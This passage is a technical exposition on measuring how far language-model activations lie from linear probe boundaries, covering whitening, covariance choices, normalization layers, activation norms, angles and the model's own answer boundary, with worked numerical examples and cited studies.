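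The Mamba result suggests that self-attention is not the only cause. The form of anisotropy also varies too much among transformers to be called "inherent". Biś and colleagues proposed in 2021 that much of anisotropy is a shift shared by the activations, and that subtracting the mean leaves them closer to evenly spread. That fits OPT and XGLM better than Qwen3 and SmolLM3, whose variance is almost entirely in two components. Anisotropy is not clearly a defect, since Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were also the best of the five families at applying what they learned in English to other languages. For measuring distance, the form of anisotropy matters more than its cause, and researchers have to check that form at the layer they probe.

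### Distance under any constant metric

A metric is a rule for measuring the length of a change in an activation. The Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. More generally, we can choose a symmetric matrix M and define the length of a change v as √(v·Mv), provided that v·Mv is positive for every nonzero v. If M is diagonal with entries 1/100 and 1, a change of ten units in the first entry has the same length as a change of one unit in the second.

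The distance from h to the hyperplane is the length of the shortest v that brings the probe score to zero. Write s for the score w·h + b. The requirement is then w·v = −s, and we can rewrite the left side as

w·v = (M^(−1/2)w)·(M^(1/2)v).

A dot product can't be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so |s| ≤ √(w·M⁻¹w) × √(v·Mv). Dividing by √(w·M⁻¹w) gives a lower limit on the length of v. The change v = −sM⁻¹w/(w·M⁻¹w) reaches that limit, so

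distance under M = |w·h + b| / √(w·M⁻¹w).

If M is the identity matrix, the denominator is ‖w‖ and we recover the Euclidean distance.

The activation h appears only in the numerator, so switching from one constant metric to another multiplies every distance to a given hyperplane by the same number and preserves their order. If a model's self-reports become less accurate near the hyperplane of one probe at one layer, the same pattern will appear under every constant metric. It may not hold under a metric that varies from point to point, or after rescaling each activation separately.

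The multiplier depends on w and M, so the choice of metric affects comparisons between hyperplanes. For example, the activation (3, 2) has Euclidean distance 3 to the hyperplane where the first coordinate is zero and 2 to the hyperplane where the second is zero. Under the metric with 1/100 and 1 on its diagonal, the distances are 0.3 and 2. If the first hyperplane were for truth and the second for being in French, the statement would be closer to losing the French property under the Euclidean metric and closer to losing the truth property under the other. Comparisons between layers or models also depend on the metric.

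A mean shared by all activations does not affect a probe's scores if the bias is fitted freely, because changing b to b − w·m cancels a shift of m in every activation. Some software, including scikit-learn's "liblinear" solver, penalizes b along with w, which makes the correction incomplete. Subtracting the training mean before fitting the probe avoids this.

### Whitened distance as a standardized score

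Whitening multiplies each activation by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is a covariance matrix of activations. Afterwards the variance is 1 in every direction, so Euclidean length in the new coordinates equals length under M = Σ⁻¹ in the old ones. Statisticians call this Mahalanobis distance. Putting it into the formula and keeping the sign gives

whitened distance = (w·h + b) / √(w·Σw).

The denominator is the standard deviation of the probe score over the activations that Σ describes. The whitened distance is therefore the number of standard deviations between an activation's score and zero. A researcher can calculate it without computing or inverting Σ, which has almost 17 million entries for a 4,096-dimensional layer. She can run the probe on a reference set of activations and divide the activation's score by the standard deviation of the reference scores.

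Whitening also removes some arbitrary differences between probes. If the two entries of every activation are equal, the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) give the same scores but different Euclidean distances. The scores have the same standard deviation, so the whitened distances are equal.

In the example with activations A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 1), the within-class variances were 100 and 1, and the LDA probe had weights (0.1, 2). The standard deviation of its score is √(0.1² × 100 + 2² × 1) = √5, or about 2.24. Dividing the scores of 1 for A and 2 for B by this gives whitened distances of 0.45 and 0.89, so B is still twice as far from the hyperplane as A. The mean-difference probe's scores of 100 and 2 have a standard deviation of about 100, which gives whitened distances of 1.00 and 0.02. The distances are now in the same unit for both probes, but A is still closer to the hyperplane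 under the LDA probe, while B is closer under the mean-difference probe.

Whitening also changes the shortest path to the hyperplane. The Euclidean path from A to the LDA hyperplane changes almost only the second number and ends near (9.98, −0.50). Under the whitened metric, the path runs parallel to the line between the class means and ends at (8, −0.4). This path mostly changes the first number, where activations vary a lot, which tends to keep the endpoint closer to activations the model produces.

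For an LDA probe, whitened distance has an exact relation to probability. Let D be the whitened distance between the two class means. D also equals the standard deviation of the LDA score, and if the classes are Gaussian, equally common and have the same covariance, the score is the log-odds. Therefore

log-odds = whitened distance × D.

The means in the example differ by one standard deviation on the first number and two on the second, so D is √(1² + 2²), again 2.24. Multiplying 0.45 and 0.89 by 2.24 gives log-odds of 1 and 2, as before.

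The same whitened distance can therefore correspond to very different probabilities at different layers. A distance of 0.89 gives a probability of about 71% where D is 1 and about 99% where D is 5. A researcher comparing layers has to decide whether "margin" means standard deviations from the boundary or strength of evidence. Reporting D lets readers convert between the two.

### When whitening changes the order of activations

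All of this assumes that the hyperplane stays in place, but it usually moves if the researcher whitens the activations before fitting a penalized probe. After whitening, an L2 penalty applies to w·Σw, the variance of the score, instead of ‖w‖², so weight on low-variance directions incurs a much smaller penalty.

Under a very strong penalty, logistic regression approaches the mean-difference probe, which puts A much farther from the hyperplane than B. If the activations are first whitened by the within-class covariance, it approaches the LDA probe, which puts B farther than A. Two researchers using the same data and penalty setting could therefore rank A and B in opposite orders if only one of them whitened the activations.

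LDA gives the same hyperplane in any linear coordinates, and so does unpenalized logistic regression if the classes overlap. A mean-difference probe's hyperplane can change with the coordinates, and fitting the probe to activations whitened by the within-class covariance gives exactly the LDA probe. A support vector machine's hyperplane can also change, because which examples are nearest to it depends on the metric.

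### Which covariance to use

A whitened distance is incomplete without a description of the activations used to compute the covariance. The total covariance measures how all activations vary around their overall mean, so it includes the difference between true and false statements. With equal numbers of both, whitening with the total covariance turns a separation of D under the within-class covariance into D/√(1 + D²/4), which is always less than 2. The separation of 2.24 in the example becomes 1.49, while separations of 10 and 20 become 1.96 and 1.99. Two layers could therefore have almost the same separation under the total covariance even if one separates the classes much better than the other.

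The within-class covariance avoids this by subtracting each class's own mean, and the log-odds formula requires it. But it includes everything that varies among true statements, such as their topics. This variation has little to do with a margin for error, because a statement about Lima couldn't easily have been about chemistry.

A nuisance covariance suits that purpose better. To estimate it, the researcher rewords a statement's supporting passage in ways that shouldn't affect how strongly it supports the statement. She records the activations, subtracts the mean for that statement, and pools the remaining variation over many statements. Whitening with this covariance expresses distance in standard deviations of ordinary rewording. If rewording changes the signed distance with a standard deviation of 0.01, an activation at 0.5 is 50 standard deviations from the hyperplane. With a within-class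 standard deviation of 1, the same activation would be half a standard deviation away. The nuisance covariance comes closest to Williamson's idea of what could easily have happened, but the experimenter has to choose which rewordings to include. Pooling also assumes that rewording affects all statements about equally.

Small datasets make these covariances harder to estimate. With 2,000 statements and 4,096 dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in at least 2,097 directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. A probe can then usually give all true training statements the same score and all false ones a different score. The within-class standard deviation of its training scores is then zero, which makes the whitened distances infinite. The standard deviation should therefore come from held-out statements.

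Fitting an LDA probe does require inverting Σ, and the usual remedy for an unstable inverse is shrinkage, which replaces Σ with (1 − λ)Σ + λvI. Here v is the average variance per direction, I is the identity matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives the LDA probe, and λ = 1 gives the mean-difference probe. In the example, v is 50.5, and A overtakes B once λ reaches about 0.02. The probe's accuracy has then fallen only from 87% to 86%, so a researcher who checks only accuracy could easily miss the reversal.

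A small λ has a large effect because the average variance is about 50 times the variance of the second number. Qwen3-8B has a similar imbalance at the layer in the table. If two of its 4,096 directions hold 98% of the variance, a λ of 0.02 roughly doubles the average variance of the others. Probes found the information about language in those other directions, so a researcher who uses shrinkage should check how much her distances change with λ.

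### Whether anything fixes the metric

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) argues that a model's input-output behaviour does not determine the right metric for its activations. Suppose an activation h feeds into a linear layer with weight matrix W. If we replace h with Dh, for any invertible matrix D, and replace W with WD⁻¹, the layer's output is exactly the same, but the lengths of the activations and the angles between them generally change.

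Cain tested this on small image classifiers. In a network trained on photographs, one choice of D stretched some directions 20 times as much as others. All the predictions stayed the same, but about 37% of images had a different nearest neighbour by cosine similarity.

The result carries over to the last step of a language model, where a token's logit, or raw output score, is the dot product of the final activation with that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves that whitening the activations and adjusting the unembedding matrix to match leaves the token probabilities unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting the same vector from every token's unembedding vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the logits equally.

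*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) divides the claim that models represent concepts as directions into a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. If h and Dh count as the same representation for every invertible D, Euclidean distance cannot be a property of the representation.

For a single fixed hyperplane, this freedom affects only the scale of the distances. Suppose we multiply the second number of every activation in the example by 10 and divide the matching LDA weight by 10. The scores stay the same, but the Euclidean distances of A and B rise from 0.50 and 1.00 to 4.47 and 8.94. Their whitened distances remain 0.45 and 0.89 because the standard deviation of the scores doesn't change. This is a good reason to prefer whitened distance when comparing layers or models, although it depends on the choice of reference set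 instead of the choice of coordinates.

The argument is weaker for a whole transformer than for one linear layer. Cain acknowledges that normalization layers and the residual stream may restrict which changes of coordinates are possible in practice. For example, a layer that divides each activation by its length still works after a rotation, which preserves Euclidean lengths, but not after most kinds of stretching. This is some reason to use Euclidean distance. But a margin for error depends on what could easily occur, and the restriction doesn't establish that equal Euclidean steps are equally likely to occur or have equally large effects.

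### Metrics based on the model's outputs

The model's output layer could also determine a metric. In 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a causal inner product, which *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) summarizes. Two concepts, such as a word's gender and its language, are causally separable if either can vary without the other. The inner product is meant to make the unembedding directions of such concepts perpendicular. For two unembedding vectors u and v, Park, Choe and Veitch propose u·C⁻¹v, where C is the covariance of unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, this is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors and then taking ordinary dot products.

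Activations must transform in the opposite way to keep the logits unchanged, so the corresponding metric for activations is M = C. Under this metric, the length of a change in the final activation is the standard deviation, over the vocabulary, of the logit changes it causes. A change that raises all logits by nearly the same amount is therefore short, and it hardly affects the model's predictions. The distance to a probe's hyperplane becomes |w·h + b|/√(w·C⁻¹w).

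*Curved Inference* (Manson, 2025) uses a similar metric, M = UᵀU, where U is the unembedding matrix, to measure movement through the residual streams of two small models. This metric adds up the squared changes in all the logits without first subtracting their average. A change that raises every logit equally therefore gets a large length, even though it doesn't affect the predictions. The paper also applies the metric to earlier layers, whose activations reach the output only after later layers have amplified, cancelled or redirected them.

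The evidence for the causal inner product is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) used a network that breaks vectors down into many rarely active features. Without whitening, the features the network learned from the unembedding matrix had no coherent meaning. This result supports some form of whitening, but any method that damped the high-variance directions might have worked.

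*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested that possibility by transferring concept directions between languages in 17 models, with and without whitening before alignment. Whitening with the true covariance of the unembedding vectors beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases. Whitening with a fake covariance, which had the same variances along randomly chosen directions, beat it in 51.0%. The specific directions given by the causal inner product therefore made no detectable difference. This is weaker evidence against the theory if the transferred vectors were differences between activations, as elsewhere in the study, because the theory applies the inverse transformation to activations.

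Acharya and colleagues also found that, in all 17 models, concept directions taken from activations lay disproportionately in directions where the unembedding vectors vary little. Random directions showed much of the same pattern, but in 13 models the concept directions showed it more strongly. Linear probes trained on Llama and Qwen models gave similar results. For such a probe, w·C⁻¹w is large, which makes causal distances small, so activations can cross the hyperplane with very little immediate effect on the logits. The concepts in this study were mostly contrasts between single words, so it's unclear whether probes for truth behave the same way.

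### Comparing signed margins across layers

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compares margins between layers in practice. Sim and Park trained probes to distinguish safe from unsafe prompts in nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, using the activation at the last prompt token. At each layer they computed three margins, with positive values on the safe side. The first was the score of a logistic probe fitted to standardized activations, the second was the distance to the mean unsafe activation minus the distance to the mean safe one, and the third compared distances to nearby examples of each class. They used 13 numbers to summarize how each margin changed across layers, then fed all 39 numbers into a final logistic regression.

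The resulting classifier had an average AUROC of 0.955, where AUROC is the probability of ranking a random unsafe prompt as more dangerous than a random safe one. The best single layer reached 0.941, and combining the raw linear scores from every layer reached 0.954. Features describing the position of the margins, such as the lowest value and the share of layers on the unsafe side, reached 0.954 alone, compared with 0.900 for features describing movement towards the unsafe side from one layer to the next. A prompt's position relative to the hyperplanes therefore predicted the benchmark labels better than its movement between layers did.

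The size of these margins is harder to compare across layers. Sim and Park standardize each activation entry, but they do not divide the linear score by ‖w‖ or by its own standard deviation. A layer whose probe has larger weights can therefore produce the lowest margin merely because its scores are larger in magnitude. The share of layers on the unsafe side avoids this problem because it depends only on signs. The margin based on class means is zero on the mean-difference hyperplane, but it is not proportional to the distance from that hyperplane. It equals the signed distance multiplied by twice the gap between the means, divided by the sum of the activation's distances to the two means. Two activations at the same signed distance can therefore have different margins.

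In a further test, Sim and Park did use a standardized quantity. For each probe, they divided the gap between the average safe and unsafe margins by the variation within each class, which gives the separation along that probe's w. They trained the probes on six benchmarks and tested them on a seventh. When the seventh was one of the three they considered hardest, the logistic probe's separation fell from 2.80 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 on the new one, while the mean-difference probe's fell only from 1.06 to 0.95. Overfitting may explain part of the logistic probe's decline, since the 2.80 was measured on prompts it was trained on.

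If scores are roughly Gaussian, we can also multiply a whitened distance by the separation to get log-odds. Using the training value of 2.80 on the new benchmark would therefore exaggerate the log-odds about threefold, even if a prompt's whitened distance were correct. To compare distances across layers, a researcher needs to estimate both the standard deviation and the separation on held-out prompts of the kind she plans to study.

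## Activation norm and normalization layers

Whitening multiplies every activation by the same matrix, whereas dividing each activation by its norm (its length) scales each one by a different factor. This can change which of two activations is closer to a hyperplane, and can move an activation to the other side. Whether to normalize matters because norms vary with layer, token position and prompt, and because transformers rescale activations before using them.

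### Dividing each activation by its length

A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −2 gives the activation h = (3, 4) a score of 3 − 2 = 1. The activation 2h = (6, 8) has the same direction but scores 4. Since ‖w‖ = 1, these scores are also the signed distances to the hyperplane. Dividing the activations by their norms, 5 and 10, turns both into (0.6, 0.8), which scores 0.6 − 2 = −1.4 and is on the false side. No activation of length 1 can score above −1, so the probe would classify every normalized activation as false.

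A researcher who normalizes activations therefore has to refit the bias. Suppose the new probe has the same w and b = −0.5. It classifies an activation as true if the first entry is more than half the norm, so the activation must be within 60 degrees of w. In the original activation space, the probe's boundary is a cone with its tip at the origin.

If the bias is zero, the cone becomes a hyperplane through the origin, and normalizing an activation can't move it to the other side. But normalizing can change which of two activations is farther from the hyperplane. For example, (3, 4) is 3 units from the hyperplane where the first entry is zero, and (2, 0) is 2 units away. After normalization, the distances are 0.6 and 1.

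When the bias is large, a small change in an activation's norm can change its score a lot. Multiplying an activation by c changes its score from s to cs + (1 − c)b. If s is 1 and b is −100, making the activation 8% longer raises the score to 9.08, and making it 8% shorter lowers it to −7.08. A bias this large can arise when activations share a large mean and w is not perpendicular to it. Centring the activations before fitting the probe doesn't solve this, because the change in length still applies to the uncentred activation. Training tends to avoid such a w if norms vary enough in the training data, but it doesn't protect against variation missing from that data.

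### What RMSNorm and LayerNorm remove

Each transformer layer contains two blocks, a self-attention block and a feed-forward block that works on one position at a time. As Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe, most major language models use a "pre-norm" design, in which each block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original:

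new activation = h + F(Norm(h)),

where F is the block's computation. The usual normalization in recent models is RMSNorm, which computes √d · h/‖h‖, where d is the number of entries in h. Every activation with 4,096 entries thus gets a length of 64, whatever its length was before.

LayerNorm, an older method, subtracts the mean of an activation's entries from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes this as a projection onto the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), followed by scaling to length √d. For example, LayerNorm gives the same result for (1, 2, 6), (2, 4, 12) and (11, 12, 16). RMSNorm gives the same result for the first two but a different one for the third.

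This difference may be small in practice. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports that activations in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama-3 8B were nearly perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1) before normalization, so subtracting the average removed little.

Both methods usually multiply each entry by a learned number, called the gain. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) points out that normalized activations lie on a sphere before this step, but remain on one only if all the gains have the same absolute value. Distances after normalization therefore depend on whether a researcher records activations before or after the gain. The model's behaviour doesn't determine which is correct, since the gain can be multiplied into the next weight matrix without changing the model's output.

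A linear probe can absorb LayerNorm's centring, gain and added constant, but not its division, because the divisor differs from token to token. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) uses this fact to isolate the effect of norm on probes that reconstruct the grammatical structure of sentences. In GPT-2, the best probe on raw activations recovered 77.6% of the links between words, compared with 77.4% for the best probe on normalized activations. The difference exceeded 1.5 percentage points only in the deepest part of the model, where norms grew sharply.

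Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found the same for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Probes trained on unit-length activations were almost as accurate as probes trained on raw ones, while probes given only the norm performed near chance. The norm therefore carries little information about the label for these concepts. A researcher still has to decide whether two activations that differ only in norm should have the same margin.

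### Why the norm can still matter

RMSNorm maps the activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) to the same vector, so the next block computes the same output for both. Suppose that output is (−4, 3). Adding it to the original activations gives (−1, 7) and (2, 11). Only the shorter activation has crossed the hyperplane where the first entry is zero. The output turned the shorter activation by 45 degrees and the longer one by about 27.

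Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, criticize the pre-norm design because a block never receives the activation's norm and so cannot adjust its output to that norm. This limitation gives raw distance a concrete meaning as a margin, since an activation farther from the hyperplane needs a larger total change from later blocks to cross it.

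This protection ends after the last block, where the model normalizes the activation once more and computes the logits from the result. Doubling the final activation doubles its distance to any hyperplane through the origin but leaves every logit unchanged.

Aparin and Gaintseva also changed the norm directly. They steered activations three quarters of the way through each model towards a concept direction, then multiplied the result by between 0.9 and 1.2, which changed its norm but not its direction. Under the strongest steering, raising the multiplier from 1.0 to 1.2 cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Results on the concept tasks changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Norm therefore affected how well the model functioned more than it affected the concept. But steering had already distorted these activations, so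 the effect on ordinary activations could be much smaller.

### Norm growth with depth

Because blocks keep adding to the residual stream, its norm tends to grow. The online post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the norm in GPT2-XL grows by about 4.5% per layer, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers. The post's favoured explanation is that LayerNorm makes it easier for a model to outweigh an old feature with slightly larger new ones than to cancel it.

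*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that activation norms grew by factors of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in a Llama model over the five layers studied. At each of those layers, norms in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times as large as in the Llama model, so raw distances to a probe's hyperplane are on very different scales in these models.

If an activation kept the same direction while its norm grew 8.8 times, its distance to a fixed hyperplane through the origin would also grow 8.8 times. A plot of raw distance against depth would then seem to show steadily rising confidence in a statement. Whitened distance removes growth that all the activations share.

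Larger norms also make later blocks less able to change the direction of an activation. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports the ratio of the length of each layer's update to the length of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio fell sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers. Training could compensate by making later layers' weights larger, but weight decay discourages this. The measurements come from ten maths problems, though the paper also examines other Llama and Qwen models.

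Growth in raw distance could therefore mean that the activation has become harder for later updates to move across the hyperplane. A researcher could test this by comparing the distance at each layer with the typical size of the remaining updates along w. The norm alone would overstate this difficulty if later updates also grew, or if they mostly pointed along w.

### Variation between prompts and positions

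Norms vary much less between prompts than between layers, provided that the researcher always uses the same kind of token. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean, three quarters of the way through each model:

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% |
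| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% |

They attribute Gemma's larger variation at the last token to where the model places its normalization layers. In a pre-norm model, normalization layers don't directly constrain the norm of the residual stream, since they rescale only the copy that a block reads. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) says that they do constrain it, and also reports similar norms across prompts in most of seven models. Similar norms at one position are an empirical regularity that researchers should check for each model.

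The much larger variation across all prompt tokens comes mainly from a few tokens with extreme norms. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks add very large values to a few entries of these tokens' activation vectors. The values persist through the middle of the model until late blocks cancel them. In the seven models tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced these values when placed at the first position. The other tokens affected are mostly delimiters, such as full stops and line breaks.

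A few huge entries dominate the norm of an extreme-norm token's activation, so normalization shrinks all the other entries to almost nothing. The activations of different extreme-norm tokens then become nearly the same vector. A probe on the raw activation could still separate true statements from false ones by giving the huge entries no weight, and its distances might look ordinary, but the next block would receive hardly any of the information the probe used.

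In the running case, the researcher saves activations at the full stop, so she needs to check that their norms are close to those at ordinary tokens. The first position is an even worse place to probe. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, point out that the first token can attend only to itself. If a model starts every prompt with the same special token, the activation there is always the same, and so is its distance to any given hyperplane.

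Extreme norms can also distort averages over tokens. Suppose the first of 20 tokens has a probe score of 500 and each of the others scores −1. The average is about 24, even though 19 tokens are on the negative side. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports a real example with a different measure, which pools activations over tokens and compares each model with a reference value. Gemma-3-12B was the only model in the main panel above the reference, and its first-position norm spiked elevenfold at one layer. Normalizing each token before pooling moved it below the reference with the others. For probe distances, a researcher can normalize each token, leave out the first position, or report the distance at one chosen token.

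### Raw distance, normalized distance and angle

The angle between an activation and a hyperplane through the origin is the smallest rotation that would bring the activation onto the hyperplane. Its sine is |w·h|/(‖w‖‖h‖). The table compares this angle with the two distances for w = (1, 0) and b = 0.

| Measure | (3, 4) | (6, 8) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | 3 | 6 | How large a vector must we add to reach the hyperplane? |
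| Distance after RMSNorm, before the gain | 0.85 | 0.85 | How far is the normalized copy from the hyperplane? |
| Angle to the hyperplane | 37° | 37° | How far must the activation turn to reach the hyperplane? |

Raw distance suits steering experiments, which add a vector to the residual stream, while normalized distance suits questions about what the next block can use. Ideally, the probe for normalized distance is trained on normalized activations. Without a bias or a gain, normalized distance equals √d times the sine of the angle between the activation and the hyperplane, so distance and angle rank activations in the same order. The angle does not depend on d, so it is easier to compare between models of different widths.

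The angle between an activation and the hyperplane still depends on the activation's norm if the hyperplane does not pass through the origin. With the earlier bias of −2, the activation (3, 4) has to turn by 13 degrees to reach the hyperplane, and (6, 8) by 25 degrees. The angle also has to be compared with the typical angle between activations. In Qwen3-8B, the average cosine similarity of 0.99 corresponds to only about 8 degrees, so a turn of 5 degrees would be large. Dividing the angle by its standard deviation across ordinary rewordings of the text would express it in the same kind of unit as whitened distance.

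In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) argues for using angles because Euclidean distance mixes up which concept is present with how intense it is, and also grows with depth. Llorente-Saguer measured the angle between each prompt's activation and the leading principal component of 200 safe prompts, then flagged prompts whose angle was unusually large or small. Across six variants of two small Qwen models, this method distinguished harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.937 to 0.964, but in two variants, Euclidean distance from the average safe activation did nearly as well.

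Harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in Qwen3.5-0.8B (about 103 degrees against 67) and smaller ones in Qwen2.5-0.5B (77 against 104). This reversal may come from the arbitrary sign of a principal component, though Llorente-Saguer treats it as a difference between model families. Reversing the component in Qwen3.5 would change its angles to 77 and 113, much like those in Qwen2.5. Labels fix the sign of a probe's w, so angles to its hyperplane don't have this problem. The study did not measure angles to a probe's hyperplane, so its results don't show that these angles make better margins than distances.

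### A feature coded by distance from a centre

All of these measures assume that the relevant boundary is a hyperplane, or becomes one after normalization. That assumption failed for one property in a small text classifier made for an interpretability puzzle. The classifier labels short texts for eight properties, including mentions of food and mentions of countries, and is more than 95% accurate on each. Linear probes on a 64-dimensional hidden layer detected seven of the properties almost perfectly, but the linear probe for countries had an AUROC of 0.487, no better than guessing. A small nonlinear probe for countries reached 0.987.

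The classifier stored whether a text mentioned food and whether it mentioned a country along nearly the same direction. The projection onto that direction was positive if the text mentioned food and negative if it did not. Its magnitude was close to zero if the text mentioned a country. The squared projection alone detected countries with an AUROC of 0.976. The two properties were statistically independent in the data, so the classifier was not relying on them occurring together.

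Distance to the food hyperplane would be a misleading margin here, because texts that mention a country lie close to it whether or not they mention food. A short distance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a text was nearly classified the other way on food. The boundary of the country region consists of two planes parallel to the food hyperplane, one on each side. If both are at distance c from it, an activation at signed distance x from the food hyperplane is | |x| − c | from the nearer plane. An activation exactly on the food hyperplane would then be as deep inside the country region as possible along this direction.

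This case is constructed and does not show that language models encode truth or any other state this way. A researcher can look for such encoding by testing whether a nonlinear probe clearly outperforms a linear one, and whether the square of the probe score predicts other properties of the text.

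## What counts as the model's own boundary

Researchers fitted all the hyperplanes discussed so far to labelled activations. A language model also has boundaries that nobody fitted, because it eventually gives one answer or another. Suppose a prompt asks whether a statement is true, and we compare only two possible next tokens, "True" and "False". The model's own boundary is the set of activations at which its later computation switches from favouring "True" to favouring "False".

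### The output hyperplane

Write z for the normalized final activation, and u_A and u_B for the unembedding vectors of the two answers. The answer-logit difference, which is the logit of A minus the logit of B, is

g = (u_A − u_B)·z,

plus a constant if the model adds biases to its logits. The model prefers A when g is positive and B when g is negative, so its boundary at this step is exactly a hyperplane. The distance from z to the hyperplane is |g|/‖u_A − u_B‖. If g is 2 and u_A − u_B has length 0.5, the distance is 4. With a length of 2, the same logit difference would give a distance of only 1.

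Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, applied this formula to image classifiers to detect images unlike the training data. Images similar to the training data tended to lie farther from the boundaries. However, the distance to a boundary also grew as an image's vector moved away from the mean of the training data, so Liu and Qin divided each boundary distance by the vector's distance from that mean.

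In a language model, the final RMSNorm removes much of this variation by giving every activation the same length. If we count the gain as part of the unembedding vectors, an activation with 4,096 entries has length 64, and a distance of 4 corresponds to an angle of about 3.6 degrees. The perpendicular to the hyperplane leaves the sphere of normalized activations, but at such a small angle the nearest point on both the sphere and the hyperplane is also about 4.00 away.

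Without biases, the boundary is also a hyperplane just before the final RMSNorm, although distances there depend on the norm.

The boundary is exactly flat only if each answer is a single token. Models often split their probability between spellings such as "True" and "true", and a researcher may want to add up the probabilities for each answer. The activations where the two totals are equal then generally form a curved surface, even at the last step.

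A distance of 4 could also be many standard deviations of the activations along u_A − u_B. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* found that, in 18 models, the unembedding vector of the predicted token was nearly perpendicular to the directions in which activations varied most. If the same holds for u_A − u_B, activations may vary little along it.

### Tracing the boundary back to earlier layers

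To find the boundary at an earlier layer, the researcher replaces the activation at one position in that layer with a vector h and runs the rest of the model. The answer-logit difference is then a function g(h), and the boundary is the set of vectors for which g(h) = 0.

This boundary is generally curved and depends on the context. In a toy model with two-number activations, suppose that

g(h) = h₁ + c·max(0, h₂),

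where c depends on the earlier text. If c is 0, the boundary is the straight line h₁ = 0. If c is −1, the boundary bends at the origin, following h₁ = 0 where h₂ is negative and h₁ = h₂ where h₂ is positive. The activation (1, 2) gives g = 1 in the first context and g = −1 in the second, so the same activation leads to "True" in one and "False" in the other.

This complicates the experiment with the gradually weakened passage. Weakening the passage changes the activation at the statement's full stop, but it also changes activations at other positions, which later layers use too. The traced-back boundary can therefore move as the activation approaches it, while a probe's hyperplane stays fixed.

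The model may also have no boundary at the chosen position. If the question follows the statement, the activation at the full stop can affect the answer only through later tokens that attend to it, and those tokens can also attend to the passage directly. If they get enough information from the passage, no replacement at the full stop will change the answer, and the distance to the boundary is infinite. This is less likely at the last token of the question, because the model computes its answer from the residual stream at that position.

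### First-order distance and its errors

For a small change v, g(h + v) is approximately g(h) + ∇g(h)·v, where the gradient ∇g(h) lists how quickly g changes with each entry of h. Setting this to zero and finding the shortest v gives the first-order distance:

|g(h)| / ‖∇g(h)‖.

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives the same formula for a classifier's inputs by replacing the boundary with a tangent hyperplane. Computing the distance takes only one forward and one backward pass through the model, and the result is exact for a flat boundary with constant slope.

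The formula uses only the slope at h, so it can miss a nearer part of the boundary. In the toy model with c = −1, the activation (3, −0.5) has g = 3 and a gradient of (1, 0), so the first-order distance is 3, but the diagonal part of the boundary is only 2.47 away.

*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) measured such errors in a 12-layer network that distinguished ships from planes. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that made the two classes equally probable. This kind of search can miss the closest point, but several algorithms almost always agreed. The first-order distance was too short by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for images farther away.

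Yousefzadeh and O'Leary got much better results by following the gradient direction until the network's decision changed. The distance to that crossing averaged 1.06 times the shortest distance they had found, but in 7% of cases the path left the range of valid images before it crossed the boundary. The gradient also pointed less accurately towards the closest boundary point for images farther from the boundary.

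*Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) gives more support to the first-order formula, which became more accurate as networks grew to 6.4 million parameters. But that test used points that two related classifiers labelled differently. Such points lie between the two classifiers' boundaries, so their distances to the boundaries were probably short, and a linear approximation is most accurate over short distances.

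In language models, the first-order distance may instead be too long. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues took pairs of prompts and mixed one prompt's activation into the other's in small steps. For dissimilar prompts, the model's output barely changed at first, then changed abruptly, then levelled off. A model that behaves like this has a small gradient at ordinary activations, which inflates the first-order distance.

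For example, suppose that after moving a distance t towards the boundary, g = 5·tanh(2 − t). The boundary is 2 units away. At the starting point, g is 4.82 and its slope has size 0.35, so the first-order distance is 13.6.

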